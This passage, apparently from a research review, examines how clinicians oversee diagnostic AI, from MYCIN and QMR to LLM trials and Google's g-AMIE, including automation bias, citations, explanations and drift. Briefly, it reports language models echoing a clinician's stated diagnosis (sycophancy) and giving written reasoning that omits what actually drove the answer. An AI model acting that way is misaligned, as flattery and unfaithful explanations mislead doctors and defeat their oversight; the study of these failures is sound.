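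The same research group then tested the effect of adding accuracy information to the recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training into two groups. As in the earlier trial, they diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating shown as a number with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

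Qazi and colleagues tested the two kinds of information only together, but the rating of each case probably accounted for most of the effect. A general accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so it cannot help doctors pick out the AI's wrong answers, and it may simply reassure them. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians trusted an AI more after seeing its performance figures. In another, showing how certain the AI was about each case improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

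Errors were easier to flag with the lights in the trial than they would be in a hospital. ChatGPT had not made the planted errors, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. Language models learn from much of the same text, so when one makes a genuine mistake, the others may make it too. All three could then rate the wrong answer highly, and the doctor would see a green light.

Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in practice. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 400 of the 450 red lights will mark real errors. If only 5% are wrong, 95 of the 135 red lights will be false alarms, and doctors who see that many may start to ignore the light. Ten wrong recommendations will also get a green or amber light, and doctors who have come to rely on the warnings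 may check those less than they would have without any warnings.

### Sources that seem to support the answer

Citations are supposed to let doctors check an AI's answer for themselves. To see how doctors use them, Chanda and colleagues had the 46 physicians in the CORA experiment each answer 16 dermatology questions without help. The physicians then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each cited passage supported the answer, and gave their own final answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

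The overall values of A and R were both close to 65%, but they conceal a sharp division. Physicians behaved very differently depending on whether they thought the citations supported the answer:

| Physician's judgement of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
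| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Resistance to wrong advice was 92% when no citation seemed to support it and only 34.8% when one did. Chanda and colleagues think the dangerous citation is one that covers the right disease or drug but doesn't establish the answer. For example, a passage might confirm that a drug treats psoriasis but contain nothing about its safety in pregnancy. A doctor who checks the source may see the right drug and disease and stop checking.

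The citations were a useful guide, so the physicians had good reason to consider them. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the physicians who resisted nearly all the unsupported wrong answers also rejected two-thirds of the unsupported right ones. Across all the disagreements in the table, the physicians were right in 141 of 219 decisions, but would have been right in 171 if they had always taken CORA's answer.

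The evidence that citations caused the drop in resistance is also weak. The two figures come from only 25 and 23 decisions. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and some of the improvement in accuracy could have come from a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, merely match the topic or contradict them. They also suggest that software should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same topic.

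### Explanations

Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations of the AI's output. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. One of the six was a randomised experiment on diagnosing hospital patients, which Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. Wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and explanations made no difference to performance.

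These counts combine very different kinds of explanation, from heat maps on images to written reasons, and the benefit depends on whether the AI is right. In two studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more correct advice. In three, they increased the damage from wrong advice. In another two, clinicians trusted the AI less once they saw its explanation for a wrong answer, which is how explanations are meant to work. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to the advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

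A recent experiment appears more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

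Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures for those errors do not support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, 30.4% of answers in the step-by-step group matched the wrong diagnosis, compared with 30.6% in the plain group. Part of the step-by-step group's advantage came from GPT-4 itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group no longer had a significant advantage.

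Radiologists did worst with the ranked list. When its top diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, they gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. Doctors learn to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. A ready-made list may lead them to settle early, because it looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives.

Showing physicians a model's reasoning after its answer does not seem to counter the effect of biased answers either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, physicians saw a model's answer first and its reasoning only on a later attempt, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce that effect.

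### Noticing that a tool has got worse

Detecting drift requires clinicians to notice a change across many cases rather than catch single errors. Schlicker and colleagues tested this with 48 participants, who learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. The participants then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal in four blocks of ten, while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

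As the AI's accuracy fell, so did the participants', from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did better than the failing AI but worse than they would have done without it. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Of the 48 participants, 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians. Adjusting for work experience or self-rated skill did not change the conclusions, but the study had so few experienced participants that it could easily have missed a difference.

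The decline was hard to notice because nobody told the participants which answers were right, so they could only compare the AI's answers with their own. A doctor who gets 80% of the sounds right, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it about 2.6 times in the first block of ten cases, 4.4 times in the second, five times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The doctor could easily mistake the first increase for a run of difficult patients. Eight disagreements in ten are hard to overlook, but they don't show whether the doctor or the AI is wrong. Among participants who gave their own answer first, confidence in that answer had fallen by the third block, although they were still as accurate as before. Trust in the AI had not clearly fallen until the fourth.

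*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 223 physicians treated imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

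In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Its effectiveness was therefore 50 for everyone, on a scale from 0 to 100. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 and 51, respectively. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they had the drug. The drug had no effect, but the physicians rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

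The labels affected what the physicians could learn. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients will see about 19 recoveries and have only three untreated patients for comparison. In the first experiment, physicians treated fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right. In the second experiment, however, they still believed that the drug worked, even though they left nearly two-thirds of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw them recover just as often as the treated ones.

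General scepticism about AI did not protect the physicians. In the first experiment, their attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug, and neither did their opinion of this AI's reliability. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been partly sensible, because the disease was unfamiliar, doctors learn to respect established classifications, and the physicians probably assumed that someone had tested the system. Real patients would also provide many other clues. But feedback in a clinic is slower and less complete than in these experiments, so doctors there may find a bad classification even harder to detect.

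### Committing to an answer first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early test of cognitive forcing, found that forcing methods reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. People who enjoy mental effort benefited most. People also tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. A 2026 experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, also supports judging first.

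Judging first showed no benefit in Schlicker and colleagues' study of heart sounds. Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and the other half saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, when the AI was always wrong, the group that judged first was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. This gap could be due to chance, because it comes from one block, each group had 24 people, and scores varied widely.

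All the advice in that block was wrong, so the 52% also gives a rough estimate of R. If the participants who judged first were right about 80% of the time on their own, they kept about 65% of their correct answers, which matches R in the earlier invented example of a clinician with a failing AI.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's advice first. Several differences could reconcile the two results.

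One difference between the studies is the form of the advice. In Xu's study, the order mattered particularly when a written explanation came first, and an explanation can direct a doctor's attention before they have formed a view. The heart-sound AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", which influences what a doctor hears much less. Having doctors judge first may protect them from a persuasive explanation but add little when the AI gives only a label.

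Deferring less to AI also does not always lead to better answers. If the AI is usually right, doctors who commit to their own diagnosis first may hold on to their mistakes. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 physicians to use a good diagnostic assistant either before or after making their own assessment. Overall scores were 85% and 82% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Jackson and colleagues' review includes one study of the order of advice, which also found better performance when the AI's answer came first.

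A third explanation is that forcing makes doctors form their own answer but gives them no reason to prefer it to the AI's. In the last block of the heart-sound study, doctors who were usually right saw the AI contradict most of their answers, and each time they had to decide again. They got no feedback and had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so many apparently doubted themselves. Forcing might work better if each disagreement led to new evidence, such as another recording or a colleague's opinion.

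Sivaraman and colleagues tried a gentler way of making doctors think for themselves. They gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases, with either a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a few options to avoid. The vaguer advice was meant to leave more of the reasoning to the doctor, but it did not help:

| What the physicians saw | Decisions that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
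|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups given advice differed significantly from physicians without it, but physicians given a single recommendation clearly did better than those given options to avoid. Physicians often improved on a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it, such as the same drug with a little more fluid, which was possible because the treatments formed a grid of doses. A doctor who hears a heart murmur has to call it normal or abnormal, with no option in between. Some participants also said the advice made them think harder about the patient, and one felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

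A doctor who tells a chatbot their diagnosis before asking for a second opinion may get the same diagnosis back. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) warns that a clinician's stated diagnosis can steer a model towards a wrong answer, which then seems to confirm what the clinician thought. Everett and colleagues saw signs of this in their transcripts, even though they had instructed the assistant to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view. Doctors who want an independent opinion should therefore write down their first diagnosis but leave it out of the chat until the model has given its own.

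## Expert-system designs: AI that works through the whole case

An AI with an expert-system design often works through a case before the doctor has formed a view. To check its answer, the doctor has to follow its reasoning or repeat the work. The reasoning of the earliest of these systems was fairly easy to follow.

### How MYCIN reasoned

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. Its knowledge consisted of about 500 rules that the team wrote with specialists. van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, gives rule 36 as an example. In plain English it runs:

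- If the organism does not hold the Gram stain (a dye that sorts bacteria into two large groups),
- and it is rod-shaped,
- and it grows without oxygen,
- then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*, a bacterium common in the gut.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Certainty factors are loosely based on probability theory but are not probabilities. When a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the lowest certainty among them by the rule's own factor. Suppose the stain and the shape are certain but the laboratory is only 0.8 sure that the organism grows without oxygen. Rule 36 then supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If another rule independently supports *Bacteroides* at 0.4, MYCIN adds 0.4 of the remaining 0.52 of doubt, which gives 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69.

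MYCIN works backwards from what it needs to establish. To identify an organism, it collects every rule that draws a conclusion about identity and tries each in turn. If a rule needs a missing fact, MYCIN looks for other rules that could supply it, and prompts the doctor for the fact only if those rules fail.

The doctor can answer a question with WHY. In van Melle's example, MYCIN asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. Typing WHY three times produces this chain:

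1. The answer will help to show whether the organism is a contaminant that got into the sample by accident (rule 39, certainty 0.4).
2. If the organism is not a contaminant, and the sample came from a normally sterile source, there is strong evidence of significant disease (rule 32, certainty 0.9).
3. If there is significant disease, and both the infection and the organism's identity are known, the organism needs treatment (rule 90, certainty 1.0).

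The doctor then types HOW to find out where the "known" identity came from. MYCIN displays rule 84, which identified the organism as a group A streptococcus with a certainty of 0.29. A specialist might well question this step, because 0.29 is weak support for something that rule 90 treats as known. The specialist can dispute that one inference without reworking the rest of the case.

A doctor can see a rule without knowing whether it is a good one. Rule 36 does not explain why such an organism is likely to be *Bacteroides*. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a study of MYCIN's explanations, argues that rules of this kind compress a deeper understanding of disease, and that only this understanding can justify them. A specialist already has it, but a junior doctor who can see which rules MYCIN used has to take them on trust.

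### Better ratings than the specialists, and no users

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs based on the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

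| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which at least five of the eight raters approved | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 62.5% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
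| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the trial shows only that it was about as good as the specialists. It also used drugs more sparingly than the hospital's own doctors, who had prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

The ratings also show how hard it is to oversee a treatment plan. The outside experts rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions and 44.5% of the Stanford specialists'. For one patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN chose penicillin, and so did four of the raters. The other four would have added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. If one of those four had been overseeing MYCIN, they would have overruled a prescription that half the raters agreed with.

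Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN's advice but not what doctors would do with it. The program worked from a summary a physician had already prepared, and nobody had to decide whether to accept the result. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN would be most valuable to doctors with little experience of these infections, but those doctors are also the least likely to notice a bad rule.

MYCIN never entered routine use, despite its good ratings. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, whether it would help patients, what it would cost and what legal issues it would raise. It was also slow to use. In the consultation that van Melle prints, MYCIN asks about 50 typed questions before it lists the likely organisms, and more before it recommends a drug. Many of the questions are about facts that would already be in the patient's chart, such as the patient's age and the site of a culture.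 It is hard to say which of these obstacles mattered most.

### The Greek Oracle

While MYCIN dealt with a few kinds of infection, INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers described it as experimental in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, and evaluated it on 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program did about as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients, but worse than the experts who discussed the cases for the journal. It could not reason about anatomy or the order of events, sometimes attributed a finding to the wrong cause, and could not explain how it reached its answer. Miller and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use.

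Greater accuracy might not have been enough to make INTERNIST-1 succeed. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) looked back on the project and concluded that the whole approach had been too ambitious, which had helped to keep doctors from accepting such systems. Under the "Greek Oracle" model, the physician hands over the case and waits for a verdict. Miller and Masarie objected that this wastes the physician's skill as an observer and gives the physician too little control. For example, a doctor at the bedside may notice that a patient looks far sicker than the blood tests suggest, but cannot enter that observation if the program accepts only answers to its own questions.

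Their successor program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), left the physician in charge. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the redesign as more interactive and controlled by the user. A doctor could enter findings to get a ranked list of diseases, or compare two diseases side by side. Even so, Miller (1994) acknowledged in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* that no single diagnostic system was widely used, though simpler diagnostic software had become common.

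*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested QMR and a rival system, ILIAD, with 216 people at three medical centres. A third were faculty physicians, a third senior residents and a third final-year medical students. After some training, each worked through nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of the two systems, and listed possible diagnoses both times.

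The correct diagnosis was on participants' lists in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it, a net gain of 5.9 percentage points. After using the system, participants added the correct diagnosis in 232 cases, about 20% of those they had originally missed, and dropped it in 117 cases, about 15% of those in which they had originally listed it.

These two shares resemble the reliance measures A and R but differ because the published figures do not separate cases in which the system listed the correct disease from those in which it did not. The study also had no control group that reviewed each case twice without the software, so some of the gains and losses may not have come from the software. Students gained more than residents and faculty. They had more room to improve, but they were also the least able to tell when the system was leading them away from a correct answer.

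### What language models changed

A doctor can paste a whole case into a language model as ordinary text and get an answer in seconds, which removes much of the labour MYCIN required. The model also covers far more conditions. MYCIN's developers had to write new rules to extend it from blood infections to meningitis, whereas a doctor can ask a general-purpose model about either, or about a rash.

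With a language model, the doctor loses the chain of rules. When MYCIN answered HOW, it printed the rules that had produced its conclusion, whereas a language model answers the same question by generating more text. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) points to research in which models' written reasoning justified answers after the fact and never mentioned the information that had driven them. Suppose a referral letter ends with "possibly lupus?" and the model diagnoses lupus. Its explanation may cite the patient's rash and painful joints, both real, and leave out the letter. A specialist who checks the explanation line by line will find nothing false in it and will not learn that the model would have given a different answer without that question.

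Doctors can check an AI's answer by reading the sources it cites, but those sources may not be relevant. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined how two models used documents retrieved by a search system. They counted a passage as relevant if it contained information that a good answer needed. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages for each question were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant (41.3% for GPT-4o and 43.0% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B).

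An irrelevant citation was also a poor warning sign. GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one, so a doctor who rejected every badly sourced statement would mostly reject correct ones. Both models are now old, and Kim and colleagues improved the results with better searching and filtering. But the two strongest models they tested were no more accurate with the improved search than when answering from memory. Although the best models may need sources least to answer accurately, users still need them to check the answers.

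Developers can also have several AI models review the case before a doctor sees it. Bokov and colleagues gave models the roles of different specialists, collected an opinion from each, and had them discuss their opinions and merge them into one report. Across 190 published cases, the merged reports scored higher than the leading specialist role's first opinion on all five comparable qualities, including factual grounding and coherence. The researchers used another language model, which they had calibrated against physicians' ratings, to produce the scores, and no doctor had to act on the reports. They also warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view. A merged report may leave out this dissent, which an overseer would want to see because it shows where the case is doubtful.

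### Physicians with the AI, and the AI alone

In the first of the modern trials, in 2024, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave physicians GPT-4 for a set of written cases. According to Everett and colleagues, who later reused the cases, the physicians did not do significantly better than with their usual resources, and GPT-4 alone did significantly better than the physicians using it. Goh's group ran a second trial in 2025, on patient management. Bokov and colleagues report that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and again had no automatic advantage over GPT-4 alone.

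One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to question the model. Everett and colleagues therefore changed the software but not the model. In their trial, discussed earlier, GPT-4 followed a long set of instructions to analyse each case separately from the physician. It then produced a table of where the two agreed and differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis, and invited the physician to discuss it.

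Physicians averaged 75% with usual resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and 82% to 85% with the AI. The AI alone averaged 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median). The difference between the AI alone and the assisted physicians was not statistically significant, and the AI's average comes from only 30 answers. The pair met one of the two standards of success set out at the start by doing better than the clinician alone, but nothing indicates that the clinician added anything to the AI.

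The scoring may favour the AI. Only four of the 19 points for each case depended on the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 rewarded plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them, which a busy physician may not write out as fully as a language model can. The second opinion still helped on the four points that would most affect a patient, where scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. However, the baseline was the same physicians' first answers, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the case a second time.

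Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for their trial's success where the 2024 trial had failed. The two trials used the same cases and scoring, and the physicians' unaided scores were nearly identical. But 32% of the earlier participants had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of the later ones. The design also guaranteed that every physician saw a full analysis from the AI, however skilled they were at asking for one. This may have mattered more than the discussion with the AI. A third of the physicians in the second-opinion group wrote nothing to the AI beyond what the procedure required, and all of them still changed their answers after reading its analysis.

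In the second-opinion group, the AI's analysis was less independent of the physician's than it looked. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI received the physician's three diagnoses with the case, its own list contained all three in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

None of this measures oversight directly, because Everett and colleagues did not report separately how physicians handled the AI's mistakes. They do describe one successful correction, in which the AI stated that a patient had a fever and a physician objected that the written case did not mention one. The AI accepted the correction and cited the recorded temperature of 99.6 °F, which is technically not a fever. The physician could catch the mistake because the written case contained the facts needed to check it.

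### When the AI also takes the history

In practice, somebody has to gather those facts. Google's g-AMIE does this too, and leaves the decision to a doctor. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

1. The AI interviews the patient by text, covering symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history.
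2. It forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to decide between them.
3. It summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to correct it, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
4. It writes a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. A primary care physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits whatever needs changing, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

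During the interview, the AI must not give individual medical advice, including a likely diagnosis or a suggested test. A second AI component screens every reply and rewrites any that contain such advice. The physician can review the case hours later because no patient is waiting in the conversation.

The researchers tested this arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews under the same restrictions. Another 20 primary care physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, supervised all three groups without knowing which interviews an AI had conducted.

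| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Important warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (AI grader) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Supervisor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

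The comparison between AI and humans deserves little weight because doctors do not normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinions, and those in the study had no training for it. Vedadi and colleagues, all employees of Google's parent company, acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians.

The last row matters more for oversight. In g-AMIE's 60 cases, the supervising physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in four, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. In 43.3% of cases, independent physicians also judged that the supervisor had not edited the patient's message appropriately. Emanuel and colleagues would expect this pattern when a reviewer is weaker than the system being reviewed.

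Some explanations of this result are more favorable to the supervisors. When a draft is already good, random changes are more likely to harm it than to help it, and the human groups' weaker drafts left more to correct. Many edits added a warning or sent the patient to more urgent care, which a diagnosis score does not measure. Others shortened the note, often by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis. The supervisors also had no training in the task. But the results give hospitals no evidence that a physician's sign-off improves the diagnosis.

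About one in eight of g-AMIE's notes contained something that did not match the interview, similar to the rate at which the humans misremembered. In one note, the AI had overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The supervisors consistently corrected such mismatches in the cases that Vedadi and colleagues examined. They had the transcript, so they could compare the note with the patient's own words.

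A supervisor cannot learn from a transcript what the patient would have said to questions the AI never asked. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, more than either human group, and a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them. But the AI chooses its later questions to decide between the diagnoses it is already considering. If it suspects a stomach ulcer or gallstones, the transcript will be full of detail about meals and pain, but it may contain nothing about breathlessness on the stairs, which could have pointed to a heart problem. The supervisor then reads a thorough interview that supports the AI's list of diagnoses, partly because that list shaped the questions.

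### The reviewer's workload

Supervising g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a whole consultation by text. The figure for whole consultations comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is approximate. Physicians took slightly longer to review the AI's cases than the humans' cases, probably because the AI's notes were much longer.

In interviews, seven of the supervising physicians said they liked the familiar format of the notes but found editing them mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at the same time. They also disliked having only two choices at the end, and wanted to be able to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. They said they would always verify certain warning signs themselves.

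Every such call uses up some of the time saved. If review takes 60% as long as a consultation, the saving disappears once the physician also has to see 40% of the patients. In the study, supervisors asked for a follow-up in 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases, which would leave a saving of about a third. Physicians who most distrust the AI's history would save the least, so a clinic that bought the system to save time has a reason to discourage the calls that make the review useful.

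Doctors can supervise an AI more closely by reviewing its replies during the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat assistant that the health company Alan offers to real patients for lower-risk complaints. A general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. This lets the doctor add a missing question while the patient is still there to answer it, but Alan must always have a doctor available.

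### Staged review with real patients

The trials by Goh, Everett and Vedadi used written cases or actors. Utah's pilot with Doctronic involves real patients, but it covers only prescription renewals, where a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. A state could still require the same kind of staged review for a system that makes the diagnosis itself, in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000.

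Such stages are better at finding common faults than rare ones, so a clean record would be only weak evidence against rare errors. Suppose a diagnostic AI makes a serious mistake in one patient in 1,000. There is a 78% chance that it makes no such mistake in the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance that it makes none in all 1,250. If physicians recognise only half of the mistakes, the chance that they find none in 1,250 reviews rises to about 54%.

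### Checking a case without the expertise

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that part of the scan, but to check a diagnosis of lupus, a doctor has to ask what else could explain the symptoms and whether the record rules those explanations out. That is most of the work of diagnosing the patient. Reading the AI's explanation is quicker, but it mainly tests whether the explanation is consistent with itself and with the record. A thorough check therefore takes nearly as much work as diagnosing the patient without the system, and a quick one is likely to miss important mistakes.

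The problem is worst in the clinics that have the most use for the system. A rural clinic with no rheumatologist would gain more from a good AI opinion on lupus than a teaching hospital with six. The clinic's general practitioner can check that the AI has the right drug allergies and hasn't overlooked a pregnancy, but may have seen lupus only twice and can't judge whether the AI has weighed an unusual blood test correctly. Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN for much the same kind of user, and Friedman's students, who gained the most from QMR and ILIAD, were in a similar position.

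Recent trials have largely not tested this situation. Nearly all the physicians in Everett's study were internists, and all the supervisors in Vedadi's were primary care physicians. Neither study compared generalists with specialists in the disease concerned, so neither can show how many more errors a specialist would have caught.

Because g-AMIE's reviewer does not have to be present during the interview, the rural clinic could send the transcript to a rheumatologist elsewhere for review. The clinic would then still depend on the scarce specialist it had hoped to do without. Consulting the expert only about some cases takes less of the expert's time. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, who have only a few weeks' training. When ASHABot cannot answer a question, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This keeps the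 experts' workload small, but the software decides which questions they see. If ASHABot gives a confident but wrong answer, the question never reaches a nurse-midwife, and the health worker, who asked because they did not know the answer, may not notice the error.

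## Add-on tools: AI that does one part of the job

Add-on tools usually leave the clinician less to check than a system like g-AMIE does, and the clinician often already has what they need to check it, as a radiologist does with the scan open. Oversight of add-on tools tends to fail because clinicians ignore them, stop using them, or forget what the tools leave out.

### How the tools enter the work

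Most add-on tools take one of four forms:

- A mark on an image. Software circles a suspicious spot on a mammogram, or points out a possible growth on live video during a colonoscopy, and the doctor looks at that spot.
- A score. The software gives each patient a number, which may decide who comes first in a queue or how many people look at a scan.
- An interrupting alert. A message appears on the screen, and the clinician has to respond before carrying on.
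- A check on a finished note. The software reads what the clinician has written and points out gaps or mistakes. Note-writing tools reverse the roles, because the software writes and the clinician checks.

Software that marks possible findings for doctors can work well. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients. Doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. Most of the extra growths were small, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

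A score from an AI tool is harder to oversee than a mark on an image. A radiologist can see when the tool has circled harmless tissue, but can't tell from a score of 4 alone that it should have been a 9.

### Two early disappointments

Computer-aided detection for mammograms reached American clinics in the late 1990s. The software marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist judged each one. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with this software and 130,000 they read without it. The radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and cleared healthy women equally often.

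False marks are one likely reason. Suppose the software puts one false mark on each mammogram, and five women in every 1,000 have cancer. The radiologist then dismisses about 200 false marks for each cancer, and may well dismiss the true mark out of habit. Newer systems, which learn from large collections of past mammograms, have largely replaced this software.

The Epic Sepsis Model had a similar problem. Epic supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, and its model used them to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at a Michigan hospital, its area under the curve was 0.63. This means that the model would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. It still flagged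 18% of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those flags was for a patient who had sepsis.

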